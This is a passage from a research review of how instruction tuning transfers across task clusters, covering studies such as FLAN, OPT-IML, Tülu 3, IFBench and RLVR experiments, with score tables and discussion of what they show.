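Qi and colleagues tried to predict transfer without any training by combining similarity with other properties of the data. In simplified notation, their score for training dataset $s$ and target $t$ is

$$\text{score}(s \to t) = Q \cdot A \cdot I \cdot D(s) \cdot \frac{P(s)}{P(t)}$$

$Q$, $A$ and $I$ are the similarities of the questions, answers and images, and $D(s)$ measures how varied the training questions are. $P$ is the untuned model's perplexity on the answers, which is higher when the model predicts them less well. A perplexity of 4 equals the uncertainty of a uniform choice among four tokens.

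The last factor makes the score asymmetric. If $s$ has a perplexity of 4 and $t$ has a perplexity of 2, the factor is 2 from $s$ to $t$ and one half from $t$ to $s$. Training on harder data should therefore help more with easier targets than training on easier data helps with harder ones.

For each target, Qi and colleagues ranked the 14 training datasets by this score and by their actual effect. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.86, so about 93 per cent of pairs of datasets were in the right order. When perplexity was left out of the score, the correlation across all their rankings fell to 0.49. Leaving out question similarity or answer similarity made much less difference, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.81 respectively.

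This is probably too optimistic for new data, because Qi and colleagues chose the score's components by testing them on the same 14 datasets and rejected others, such as answer length, that made the match worse. The score did work on those datasets, where mixtures weighted by it averaged 71.0, compared with 67.6 for equal shares and 70.8 for weights based on measured gains.

#### Automated scores and a second collection

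Siboni and Rostami's scoring leaves some doubt about what the effects mean. No person judged the answers, and an answer to an open question counted as correct if its embedding had a similarity above 0.85 to that of a reference answer, either as a whole or averaged over sentences.

The chosen mixtures also changed the form of the answers. For critiques on Mistral, 94 per cent of answers had more than one sentence after training on all seven types, but only 0.2 per cent did after training on the chosen mixture. When Siboni and Rostami counted only one-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two of the other effects disappeared or reversed. Some of the measured transfer is therefore probably just a change in style.

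The effects carried over well between models but poorly between text collections. For the three reasoning targets, the effects on Qwen3-32B and Mistral correlated at 0.88. On cancer abstracts, Qwen3-32B's effects correlated at only 0.55 with its own effects on the first collection, and at 0.28 with Mistral's. In a check on existing runs, choosing mixtures by their measured effects gave no benefit on the abstracts.

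The cancer collection had about a tenth as many test questions and much less training material, so noise could explain much of the disagreement. Critiques were still the most harmful type for multi-hop questions in that collection. But if the disagreement is real, even a question type is too broad a unit for predicting transfer, because its effect depends on the texts the questions are based on.

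### What cluster membership stands for

Cluster membership is a proxy for features that tasks in the same cluster tend to share: the form and length of the answers, the labels and how common each one is, the kind of text, and the skill required. It predicts transfer well when the tasks in a cluster do share these features. Question-answering datasets often share most of them, which may be why that family mattered so much for GPT-2 Large in the MetaICL experiments. Classification datasets often share only the form and length of the answers.

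The same reasoning helps explain the NLI results. QNLI is in the same cluster as MNLI but, unlike SNLI, shares few of the properties that seem to matter for transfer. Its benefit to MNLI is small and unreliable, as we would expect if being in the same cluster does not in itself improve transfer.

Grouping tasks by their results gives different clusters from grouping them by name. Krishna and colleagues looked for groups of test datasets on which their models' scores rose and fell together. One group combined mathematics and code with Flipkart reviews, and another combined the sentiment datasets with toxic language and PAWS. These groups are no more trustworthy than the hand-made ones, because the study had only eleven models and label preferences affected many of the scores. But they do show how much clusters depend on the criterion used to define them.

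None of these studies separates the skill that tasks in a cluster share from the answer format they share. An experiment could do so by training one model on sentiment reviews with MNLI's three labels and another on MNLI items with sentiment labels, then testing which does better on a new NLI dataset. If the result depended on the labels, much of what researchers have counted as transfer within a cluster would be practice in giving a certain kind of answer. If the MNLI items helped with either set of labels, the cluster would reflect a skill that the model can transfer between tasks.

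## Do more tasks, more variety or larger models remove the limit?

Training on more tasks raises scores on out-of-cluster tasks, up to at least 1,000 training tasks. But the benefit of each added task becomes very small on average, some tasks lower scores, and a thousand unrelated tasks can help less than a small amount of related data. Larger models score higher after tuning, but the scaling experiments don't show that size closes the gap between related and unrelated tasks.

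### Scaling at three distances

Wei and colleagues found that held-out scores rose as they added training clusters, up to seven. Iyer and colleagues went much further, training OPT 30B on random sets of 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 tasks, each set containing the smaller ones, and on all 1,531 tasks. Every model trained for 2,000 steps, so those with larger sets saw fewer examples of each task.

They tested each model on twelve categories at three distances:

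- Four categories were out-of-cluster: cause-and-effect questions, grammar correction, word analogies, and a pronoun task designed to detect stereotypes.
- Five held-out categories belonged to clusters in the full mixture: reading exercises from RACE, exam questions from MMLU, news summaries, toxic language and step-by-step reasoning.
- Three used new examples of trained tasks: SQuAD, dialogue and CNN/DailyMail.

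The table averages the results over the categories at each distance, first without examples and then with five. The five-example averages leave out summarisation. Most scores are ROUGE-L and the rest are accuracy, so changes within a column mean more than differences between columns.

| Training tasks | Out-of-cluster | In-cluster held-out | Trained | Out-of-cluster, 5 examples | In-cluster held-out, 5 examples | Trained, 5 examples |
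|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 14.9 | 44.0 | 61.3 | 31.3 | 49.1 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 21.1 | 45.1 | 65.3 | 34.7 | 50.2 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 26.9 | 44.4 | 70.5 | 31.4 | 49.8 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 37.1 | 44.9 | 72.7 | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 70.7 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

When the number of training tasks increased from 16 to 1,024, the zero-shot score rose by 19 points on out-of-cluster categories and by 22 on in-cluster ones, while scores on trained tasks barely changed. If models generalised only within their training clusters, the out-of-cluster score should not have risen, because none of the added tasks came from the clusters being tested.

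The similar gains at the two distances are only weak evidence against the weak claim, because the two columns have different target tasks. A random set of 16 tasks also can't cover many clusters, so some of the "in-cluster" categories probably had no related task in the smaller mixtures.

Much of the zero-shot gain from adding training tasks seems to come from the model getting better at working out what the task is. On cause-and-effect questions, the score without examples rose from 17.1 with 16 training tasks to 62.1 with all of them. With five examples in the prompt, it rose only from 50.3 to 59.6. The model tuned on 16 tasks could evidently do much of this task once it had seen how the answers should look.

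Examples didn't have that effect on RACE, where the score rose from 15.3 to 65.1 without them and from 24.4 to 58.0 with them. Every mixture contained SQuAD, which is in the same question-answering cluster, but SQuAD answers are phrases from the passage, whereas RACE questions are multiple choice with four options. With 16 training tasks, the model scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so having a related task in the mixture helped it little.

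Training on more tasks didn't improve performance on reasoning tasks. The zero-shot score was 4.5 with 16 tasks and 2.6 with 1,531. When Iyer and colleagues made worked reasoning just 1 per cent of the mixture, the score rose from 2.4 to 31.3. The reference answers for these tasks include the working, so a model that gives only the result gets almost no credit. The increase therefore shows that the model learned to write out steps, but not necessarily that it reasoned better.

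### More clusters instead of more tasks

Iyer and colleagues also varied the number of clusters, adding the largest clusters first. They always included question answering, summarisation and dialogue, because the test tasks that the models had trained on came from those clusters.

| Training clusters | Out-of-cluster | In-cluster held-out | Trained | Out-of-cluster, 5 examples | In-cluster held-out, 5 examples | Trained, 5 examples |
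|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.4 | 32.9 | 44.2 | 71.9 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| 16 | 51.0 | 35.8 | 44.0 | 71.9 | 45.2 | 50.0 |
| 64 | 52.1 | 38.6 | 43.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 49.6 |
| 93 | 54.5 | 37.3 | 44.2 | 70.7 | 44.8 | 48.9 |

Going from 4 clusters to 93 raised scores on out-of-cluster categories by just 2 points without examples, and lowered them by about 1 point with examples. The first four clusters already contained 673 tasks, which left less to gain. By interpolation from the earlier table, a random set of 673 tasks would score about 51, so spreading the same number of tasks over more clusters had no clear advantage.

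The average stayed nearly flat as clusters were added, but grammar correction rose from 65.6 to 85.4 and word analogies fell from 32.5 to 13.5. Among in-cluster tasks, toxic-language detection accounts for the whole gain, rising from 36.4 to 61.6. The smallest mixture may not have included its cluster, in which case the rise partly reflects the addition of related tasks.

### Where the curves level off

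Wang and colleagues found that the score of a 3-billion-parameter T5 on their twelve held-out categories grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks, up to the full 757. In a log-linear curve, each doubling adds the same amount:

$$\text{score}(n) = a + b \log_2 n$$

If $b$, the gain per doubling of tasks, is 3, going from 16 tasks to 32 adds 3 points, and so does going from 512 to 1,024. Scores keep rising, but each 3-point gain requires twice as many new tasks as the one before. OPT 30B's zero-shot scores on tasks outside its training clusters follow this pattern up to 1,024 tasks, rising about 3 points per doubling.

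*The Flan Collection* (2023) reports the same kind of growth on held-out tasks for T5 models of five sizes, with the highest scores when training used the full set of more than 1,800 tasks. Scores on trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less. The best mixture for new tasks may therefore not be the best for trained ones.

OPT 30B's results show signs of a limit. Adding the last 507 training tasks raised its score on out-of-cluster categories by 1 point without examples in the prompt and lowered it by 2 points with examples. These are single runs, so the curve may have levelled off or the differences may be noise. *The Flan Collection* also cautions against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to their diversity and quality. Its analysis counts every task equally, even though two tasks may be nearly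 identical.

More examples of the same tasks help much less. Wang and colleagues found that the score on held-out tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task. They suggest that using more examples could fit the model too closely to the training tasks.

### What a larger model adds

A larger model can make up for a smaller set of tasks. Wang and colleagues got a score of 48.0 from a 770-million-parameter T5 trained on 757 tasks and 48.4 from the 3-billion-parameter version trained on 128. Held-out scores rose with every increase in model size.

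The table compares the average scores of Iyer and colleagues' final models, OPT-IML 30B and 175B, with those of their untuned base models on several test collections. "Examples" means up to 32 examples for OPT's own tests and five for the rest.

| Test collection | 30B, no examples | 30B, examples | 175B, no examples | 175B, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT's 14 tasks | 59.2 → 66.3 | 60.5 → 64.4 | 61.4 → 68.2 | 69.9 → 70.3 |
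| 15 FLAN tasks | 39.2 → 60.9 | 43.1 → 58.3 | 40.6 → 65.7 | 45.8 → 65.6 |
| 12 tasks with T0's style of prompt | 44.9 → 48.3 | 45.9 → 50.1 | 46.5 → 53.2 | 48.8 → 55.6 |
| 3 Super-NaturalInstructions categories | 32.3 → 47.9 | 44.8 → 46.9 | 33.3 → 51.5 | 45.2 → 53.0 |

For the 175B model, the zero-shot gain ranges from 7 to 25 points, and the choice of prompts explains much of that range. On StoryCloze, tuning added only 0.4 points with OPT's own prompt, which researchers had refined to suit base models, but raised the score from 57.0 to 95.0 with a varied set of prompts. Iyer and colleagues suggest that one benefit of tuning is that it reduces the need for careful prompts.

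The third row understates the gain because of CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether a sentence contains a stereotype. OPT scored 85.5 on it at both sizes, with and without examples, so it probably gave the same answer to every item. OPT-IML 175B scored 34.4. Without this test, the 175B model's zero-shot gain in that row is 12 points instead of 7.

Tuning also raised inference scores a lot, although Iyer and colleagues had held out textual entailment as a category. With FLAN's prompts, OPT 175B went from 53.8 to 80.9 on RTE, from 33.3 to 46.1 on ANLI round 1 and from 32.8 to 63.9 on SNLI. But they separated training tasks from test tasks less strictly than FLAN did. Their training prompts include a task that asks whether two sentences have the same meaning. Their list of reasoning data also contains e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Their rule against training on the source of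 a test task should have excluded e-SNLI, but if it stayed in, the SNLI score isn't an out-of-cluster result.

OPT-IML had about 25 times as many training tasks as FLAN, but it did slightly worse on all three rounds of ANLI and better on MNLI and SNLI. The base models differ too much to tell from either result what the extra tasks contributed.

Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Iyer and colleagues tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT in the same way as their larger models, and its zero-shot average on OPT's 14 tasks rose from 54.4 to 56.9. All of the gain came from two inference datasets, CB and RTE, while the other twelve tasks fell by an average of 0.2 points. CB and RTE accounted for four fifths of the 30B model's gain but only half of the 175B model's, so the largest model improved on a wider range of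 tasks, including BoolQ and a set of pronoun puzzles.

Tuning may also improve a stronger base model less. In 2022, Chung and colleagues tuned Google's T5 and PaLM models on 1,836 tasks. According to figures compiled by Iyer and colleagues, tuning raised MMLU scores, with examples in the prompt, from 25.9 to 54.9 for T5 11B, from 55.1 to 59.6 for PaLM 62B, and from 71.3 to 73.5 for PaLM 540B. The larger models scored higher after tuning but gained less from it, as we would expect if tuning mostly makes an existing ability easier to use.

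### Why a rising curve doesn't mean that every task helps

A curve that rises with the number of tasks is easy to read as advice to add every task available. Siboni and Rostami prove that it can't support that advice. As in their measurements of transfer, each task $S$ has an effect $\beta_S$ on the target. They then add a bonus of $\gamma$ for each of the $d$ tasks in the mixture:

$$y = \mu + \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma d, \qquad d = \sum_S z_S$$

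The number of tasks is just the sum of the indicators $z_S$, which are 1 for tasks in the mixture and 0 for the rest. Now raise every task's effect by a constant $c$ and lower the bonus by the same $c$. The score of a mixture gains $c$ for each task it contains and loses $c$ for each task counted in the bonus, so the total change is zero:

$$c\sum_S z_S - cd = cd - cd = 0$$

The predictions are the same for every mixture, whatever the value of $c$, so no amount of data can separate a bonus for having more tasks from a higher average effect of the tasks themselves.

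Suppose a model scores 50 on some target, and three training tasks, A, B and C, have effects of +4, +4 and −2.

| Number of tasks | Mixtures and scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 54, B: 54, C: 48 | 52 |
| 2 | A and B: 58, A and C: 52, B and C: 52 | 54 |
| 3 | A, B and C: 56 | 56 |

The average score rises by 2 points with each added task, which is the mean of the three effects. The best mixture is A and B, and adding C lowers its score by 2 points, but a researcher who plotted only the averages would conclude that three tasks are best. The same seven scores also fit effects of +2, +2 and −4 with a bonus of 2 points per task. We can't tell from the scores which description is right, but under either one, C should be left out.

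The second part of the proof shows that if a researcher fits a straight line to accuracy against the number of tasks, the slope is a weighted average of the individual tasks' effects. The weights are equal if every task appears equally often at every mixture size. In Siboni and Rostami's runs, the slopes and the average effects had a correlation of 0.90 across twelve combinations of model, collection and target.

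A slope can be misleading. On multi-hop questions, one of their targets, Qwen3-32B's average accuracy rose from 24.7 per cent with one type of training question to 32.1 with six, then fell to 22.0 with all seven. The six-type mixture left out critiques, the type that lowers multi-hop accuracy the most. Overall, the number of types explained 11 per cent of the variation in accuracy within each target on Qwen3-32B and almost none on Mistral, whereas the choice of types explained about 75 per cent on both.

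This argument makes the OPT 30B scaling curve weaker evidence for including every task. Going from 16 tasks to 64 added 5.7 points on out-of-cluster categories, or about 0.12 per task. Going from 256 to 1,024 added 7.4 points, or about 0.01 per task. With an average so close to zero, a large share of the added tasks could have been harmful even as the curve rose. Tasks surely overlap in what they teach, so their effects won't add up as they do in the example, but Siboni and Rostami show that the same ambiguity arises when tasks interact in pairs or larger groups.

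### One task against three hundred

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, found that a model tuned on a single task can beat one tuned on more than 300. The single-task model's mean accuracy was 3.2 per cent higher on 11 unseen datasets and 1.3 per cent higher on 13 BIG-Bench datasets. We might expect such a result if the choice of tasks matters more than their number.

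This is more evidence against the strong claim, since one training task can hardly represent the clusters of so many test datasets. But the finding is about a well-chosen task, which somebody has to know how to choose, and doesn't show that a typical task is as good as 300. Choosing the task by its test scores also exaggerates its advantage. If 300 single-task models were equally good and their average scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would appear nearly 3 points better than the typical one.

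Jang and colleagues propose keeping a separate model for each training task, partly to avoid negative transfer, and report that merging such models can combine their skills. Their work suggests that some of the performance lost with a large mixture of tasks comes from training one set of weights on all of them.

Most later work on choosing tasks has looked for something between the two extremes. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) describes a method that weights 309 tasks based on how models tuned on single tasks relate to each other. The main mixture gives nonzero weight to 206 tasks. That number depends on a setting of the method, and falls smoothly to 67 as the setting decreases, so being left out of the main mixture doesn't mean the other 103 tasks are harmful.

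### The best number depends on the budget

When the number of training examples is fixed, adding a task leaves fewer examples for the others. An even split of 1,000 examples gives two tasks 500 each but five tasks only 200 each. Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, compared 51 mixtures drawn from five tasks: programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing. Training on one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and some mixtures of three worked best with larger ones.

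The trend may arise because a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn each task, so a small budget can't support many tasks. Siboni and Rostami point out that it is equally consistent with an average task effect that changes with the budget, which they prove can't be distinguished from an effect of the number of tasks. Which tasks were used clearly mattered too. Jung and Jung found that programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered with each other.

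They also tested the models on the same five tasks used for training. Their results therefore concern how to share a budget among known tasks, and may not apply to tasks outside the mixture. A broad mixture can help on new tasks even when it lowers scores on the trained ones, as the peak at 200 tasks in *The Flan Collection* suggests.

### Variety of meaning

Variety is hard to define for real tasks because they differ in so many ways. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025), in *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, avoided this problem with an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given the rule "aa becomes bac" and the input "caaba", the model should output "cbacba". They trained small models from scratch, so pretraining could not help.

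One experiment kept the total at a million training examples and varied the number of different text-replacement rules. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules failed on new rules, however many examples of each they had seen, while models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded even with few examples of each. This jump suggests that the models needed the combined effect of many rules to learn the general operation of replacing text, because small, separate effects from each rule would have added up to a steady rise.

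Training on many rules wasn't enough if the rules were too alike. In a further experiment, the string that a rule replaced always had a regular structure, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), a repeated block ("abcabc") or a mirrored one. Zhang and colleagues trained models on strings with many repetitions and tested them on strings with fewer. Models trained on a single kind of structure failed. Models trained on all three kinds still failed with 500 or fewer rules, but did much better with 5,000.

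These models largely fit the strong claim, since narrow training left them unable to handle instructions outside it. But they had no pretraining, which gives a language model far more to start with. Zhang and colleagues found no such threshold when they tuned Mistral 7B to apply algebraic rules such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$ inside longer expressions. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, accuracy on unseen rules rose from 44 per cent after training on 10 rules to 80 per cent after training on 40. On more deeply nested expressions, it rose from 33 to 58 per cent.

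Variety also helped in more realistic training, up to a point. DeepSeek-Coder, a programming model with 6.7 billion parameters, averaged 64.2 per cent on coding tests after tuning on 20,000 programming examples. Replacing 2,000 of those with general instructions raised the average to 67.1, slightly above the 66.4 it reached with 75,000 programming examples. Replacing 5,000 gave an average of 64.5. Differences this small are only suggestive, because one of the tests has just 164 problems.

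More varied training data helped Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, much more with carrying out unfamiliar requests than with knowledge, mathematics or programming. The model averaged 39.1 over a broad set of tests after tuning on 20,000 mathematics, programming and logic problems, and 41.7 after tuning on 80,000. It averaged 44.9 after tuning on 20,000 examples, half of them from OpenOrca, a general collection derived from FLAN's data. Most of that improvement came from a test of following precise instructions, where the score rose from 25.3 to 43.9. The average on the other tests, which measure knowledge, mathematics and programming, rose only from 47.3 to 49.0.

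## Do models of 2025 and 2026 still show the pattern?

Recent models still follow the kinds of instructions they were trained on much better than unfamiliar kinds, although scores on both have risen a lot. The evidence is less direct than FLAN's, because outside researchers can't leave a task cluster out of a leading model's training. The closest substitutes are experiments on open models and tests that use instructions developers hadn't trained for.

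### Why FLAN's test is hard to repeat

To leave out a cluster, researchers must know what is in the training mixture. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models in a public chatbot ranking had publicly available post-training data. The data for the paper's own Tülu 3 models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, is public. The paper also lists eleven kinds of task that developers typically train on, including summarisation, classification and fact-checking, so a modern mixture probably overlaps with most of FLAN's clusters.

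The NLI datasets RTE, CB and MNLI have been on the web for years, both in their original form and rewritten as instructions. A base model from 2025 was probably pretrained on some of this data, and leaving it out of the tuning data wouldn't make it new to the model. Lambert and colleagues removed tuning items that matched their tests, but they couldn't remove anything from Llama 3.1's pretraining data.

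Instruction tuning is also no longer the last step. Many developers follow it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the size and direction of the push on answer $i$ depend on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

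where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If 4 of 16 answers pass and earn a reward of 1, each of them gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If none pass, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the prompt. RLVR therefore builds on what a model can already do some of the time, and it needs tasks whose answers a program can check.

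### 25 familiar constraints and 58 new ones

The closest modern equivalent of a held-out cluster is a held-out set of output constraints, such as a word limit or a required keyword. The usual test, IFEval, adds such constraints to ordinary requests and checks the responses with short programs. It has only 25 constraint templates, and some developers have generated training data from them. For *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new constraints and combined them with unpublished user requests to make IFBench, a test of 300 prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

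The first three rows of the table come from Pyatkin and colleagues, and the others from *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a later family of fully open models.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 31.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 93.8 | 68.1 |

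GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, also scored below 50 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to the familiar constraints. The gap alone can't show this, because the researchers chose challenging constraints, and a person would also find the alphabet rule harder than a word limit.

An experiment by Lambert and colleagues is better evidence, because it changes the training data and keeps the tests fixed. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on IFEval and on IFEval-OOD, a set of 52 new constraints, some of which were later reused in IFBench. Leaving out synthetic data that targeted particular skills, including precise instruction following, lowered the model's score on IFEval's familiar constraints from 72.8 to 53.6 but barely changed its score on the new ones, which went from 17.6 to 18.0.

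#### Training on more constraints

Training on a wider range of constraints did improve performance on new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to train a version of Tülu 3 8B from before its final training stage on the 25 IFEval constraints and 29 more, none of which are in IFBench. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Gains on the new constraints ranged from 8 points on counting to 41 on rules about word choice.

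A gain of 19 points on untrained constraints counts against a strict version of the strong claim, but it does not show generalisation to a new cluster. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the 29 training constraints to teach skills such as copying, counting and formatting, which IFBench also tests, so most of IFBench is closer to a held-out task from a trained cluster.

Models can follow a familiar constraint less well when only its number changes. In one experiment, the training prompts set different numerical limits from the test prompts, such as 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in testing. Models trained this way consistently scored lower than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better.

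Pyatkin and colleagues also left out one category of constraint at a time. Removing length limits or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while removing rules about capital letters or output format made almost no difference. The starting model already scored higher on capitals (83 per cent) and format (94) than on keywords (79) and length (69). As with the older models, the starting model's existing ability seems to explain much of the result.

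The choice of training method mattered less for new constraints than for old ones. Pyatkin and colleagues used the same prompts to compare RLVR with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. RLVR led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7 against 79.7) but by only 1.3 on IFBench (30.6 against 29.3). The IFBench lead is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 2.6 points for a score near 30 on 300 prompts.

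#### Obeying the constraint and neglecting the task

Some of the improvement came from models satisfying the constraint at the expense of the request. In one example, the user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices and required a long answer containing certain words. The trained model only repeated those words. The model whose IFBench score rose to 44.6 also fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers to general requests.

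Pyatkin and colleagues then added a second reward for answering the request well. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30, leaving a gain of under 5 points. They stopped that run after 1,100 steps, so longer training might have recovered more. Still, much of what carried over to new constraints may have been a habit of prioritising constraints, much as older models carried over an answer format.

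#### IFBench after its release

The highest scores on *IFBench Benchmark*, a regularly updated ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, are 83.3 per cent for Grok 4.3 and 82.9 per cent for both Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3. Models have become much better at following these constraints, but we can't tell how much of the improvement is generalisation. Pyatkin and colleagues published their training constraints and checking programs along with the test, and the Olmo 3 developers included some of those constraints in their tuning data. The developers also used IFBench to guide their work, so it was no longer an unseen test for Olmo 3.

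Other evidence suggests that training on one set of instructions can help with another. *LIFT* (2026) describes two newer benchmarks, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, whose makers rewarded models for meeting criteria written by experts. Scores on held-out instruction-following tests also rose. Neither group released its training data, so outsiders can't check how similar the held-out tests were to it.

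### Test suites that developers kept unseen

Some open projects set aside a group of tests and looked at the scores only once the model was finished. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues set aside an unseen test for each skill they were developing. The unseen tests are mostly harder than the ones used during development, so the raw scores aren't comparable. The table therefore shows how much each score changed between the instruction-tuned model and the final model, which also went through preference tuning and RLVR.

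| Skill (development test, unseen test) | 8B, development | 8B, unseen | 70B, development | 70B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Programming (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
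| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

On average, the later stages helped about as much on unseen tests as on development tests. They improved scores on unseen programming problems only for the larger model, although Lambert and colleagues report the improvement without that qualification. The smaller model's score fell by about six of the 148 problems, which is too few to mean much.

The overfitting is clearest in mathematics. The 70B model gained 9 points on MATH and none on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues attribute this mainly to formatting. MATH often requires LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models kept using it on DeepMind Mathematics, which didn't need it. This disrupted their working and caused errors in extracting their answers.

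The benefit of the mathematics data carried over to a differently written test. Leaving that data out of the tuning mixture lowered the 8B instruction-tuned model's score by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 on DeepMind Mathematics. By contrast, the synthetic instruction data in the same mixture helped only on the familiar constraints.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also uses a held-out suite and reports that development gains "largely translate" to it. The Olmo 3 developers held out HELMET, a set of tests on long documents. At the longest length tested, their 32-billion-parameter base model ranked fourth of five similar models on the development test and third on HELMET, although the two tests partly overlap.

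In these projects, "unseen" tests are ones whose scores the developers hadn't looked at, though the training mixture could still include tasks from the same cluster. Good results on such a suite show that a model isn't just fitted to particular tests. They give little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task, because the developers trained for every skill in the suite.

The Olmo 3 developers' experiments on their tuning data come closer to measuring transfer between kinds of task. They started with 100,000 examples of reasoning and added up to 100,000 of another kind. Adding instructions with precise constraints raised the IFEval score from 35.7 to 70.4 and the MMLU score from 52.4 to 64.1, but lowered the score on a programming test from 35.4 to 25.0. Examples about output constraints are very unlikely to have taught the model exam knowledge, so the MMLU gain probably comes from giving answers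 in a form that the scorer accepts.

### Mathematical training by imitation and by reward

The training method may matter as much as the training data. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025, later published at ICML 2026), Huan, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two ways, using only mathematics problems. In supervised tuning, the model learned to imitate worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. In reinforcement learning, it generated its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

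| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
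| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (output constraints) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised tuning worked about equally well on mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised all eight scores outside mathematics, while supervised tuning lowered six of them. The gains outside mathematics contradict the strong claim, while the losses resemble the harm that narrow training did to older models.

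Answer format affects several of these numbers. HaluEval normally requires a yes-or-no judgement, so a score of 2.3 probably means the scorer couldn't use most of the answers. The gains of more than 50 points on ACPBench may also be partly due to format.

Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 published reasoning models, using an index that divides a model's relative gain outside mathematics by its relative gain in mathematics. The index is unstable: one of their own supervised models scores 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, even though its programming and medicine scores fell. The index is that high because the model's ACPBench score started so low that its rise counts as a gain of almost 550 per cent.

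They suggest that supervised tuning does more harm because it shifts the model's internal representations further. The shift on mathematics problems was more than twice as large after supervised tuning (19.2 against 8.5). But on the tasks where supervised tuning did the most damage, the shifts were almost equal (38.2 against 36.9), so this measure doesn't explain the damage well.

The two models also differ in the use of a reward and the source of their training text. The supervised model learned from another model's text, while the model trained with a reward learned from its own. Supervised tuning on the model's own correct solutions would show which of these makes the difference.

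### Reinforcement learning in one domain at a time

Experiments in several domains show that mathematics is unusually easy to improve by training on other subjects. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 14 million examples, then trained five copies of the tuned model with RLVR, each in a single domain. The table gives each copy's change in points from the tuned model.

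| Test | Mathematics training | Programming training | Science training | Instruction training | Tool-use training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | +21.6 | +5.6 | +8.7 | +11.8 | +1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +3.7 | +9.1 | +1.7 | +4.9 | +7.0 |
| GPQA (science) | +15.8 | +3.9 | +11.1 | +6.9 | +3.4 |
| IFBench (output constraints) | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +21.1 | +2.4 |
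| BFCL (tool use) | +0.3 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +9.1 |

Only training on tool use improved tool use, which is almost exactly what the strong claim predicts. The researchers' explanation is that training in the other domains included no tool calls or multi-turn exchanges. The IFBench results fit the claim nearly as well. But mathematics, programming and science all improved after training in other domains, and science gained more from mathematics training than from science training.

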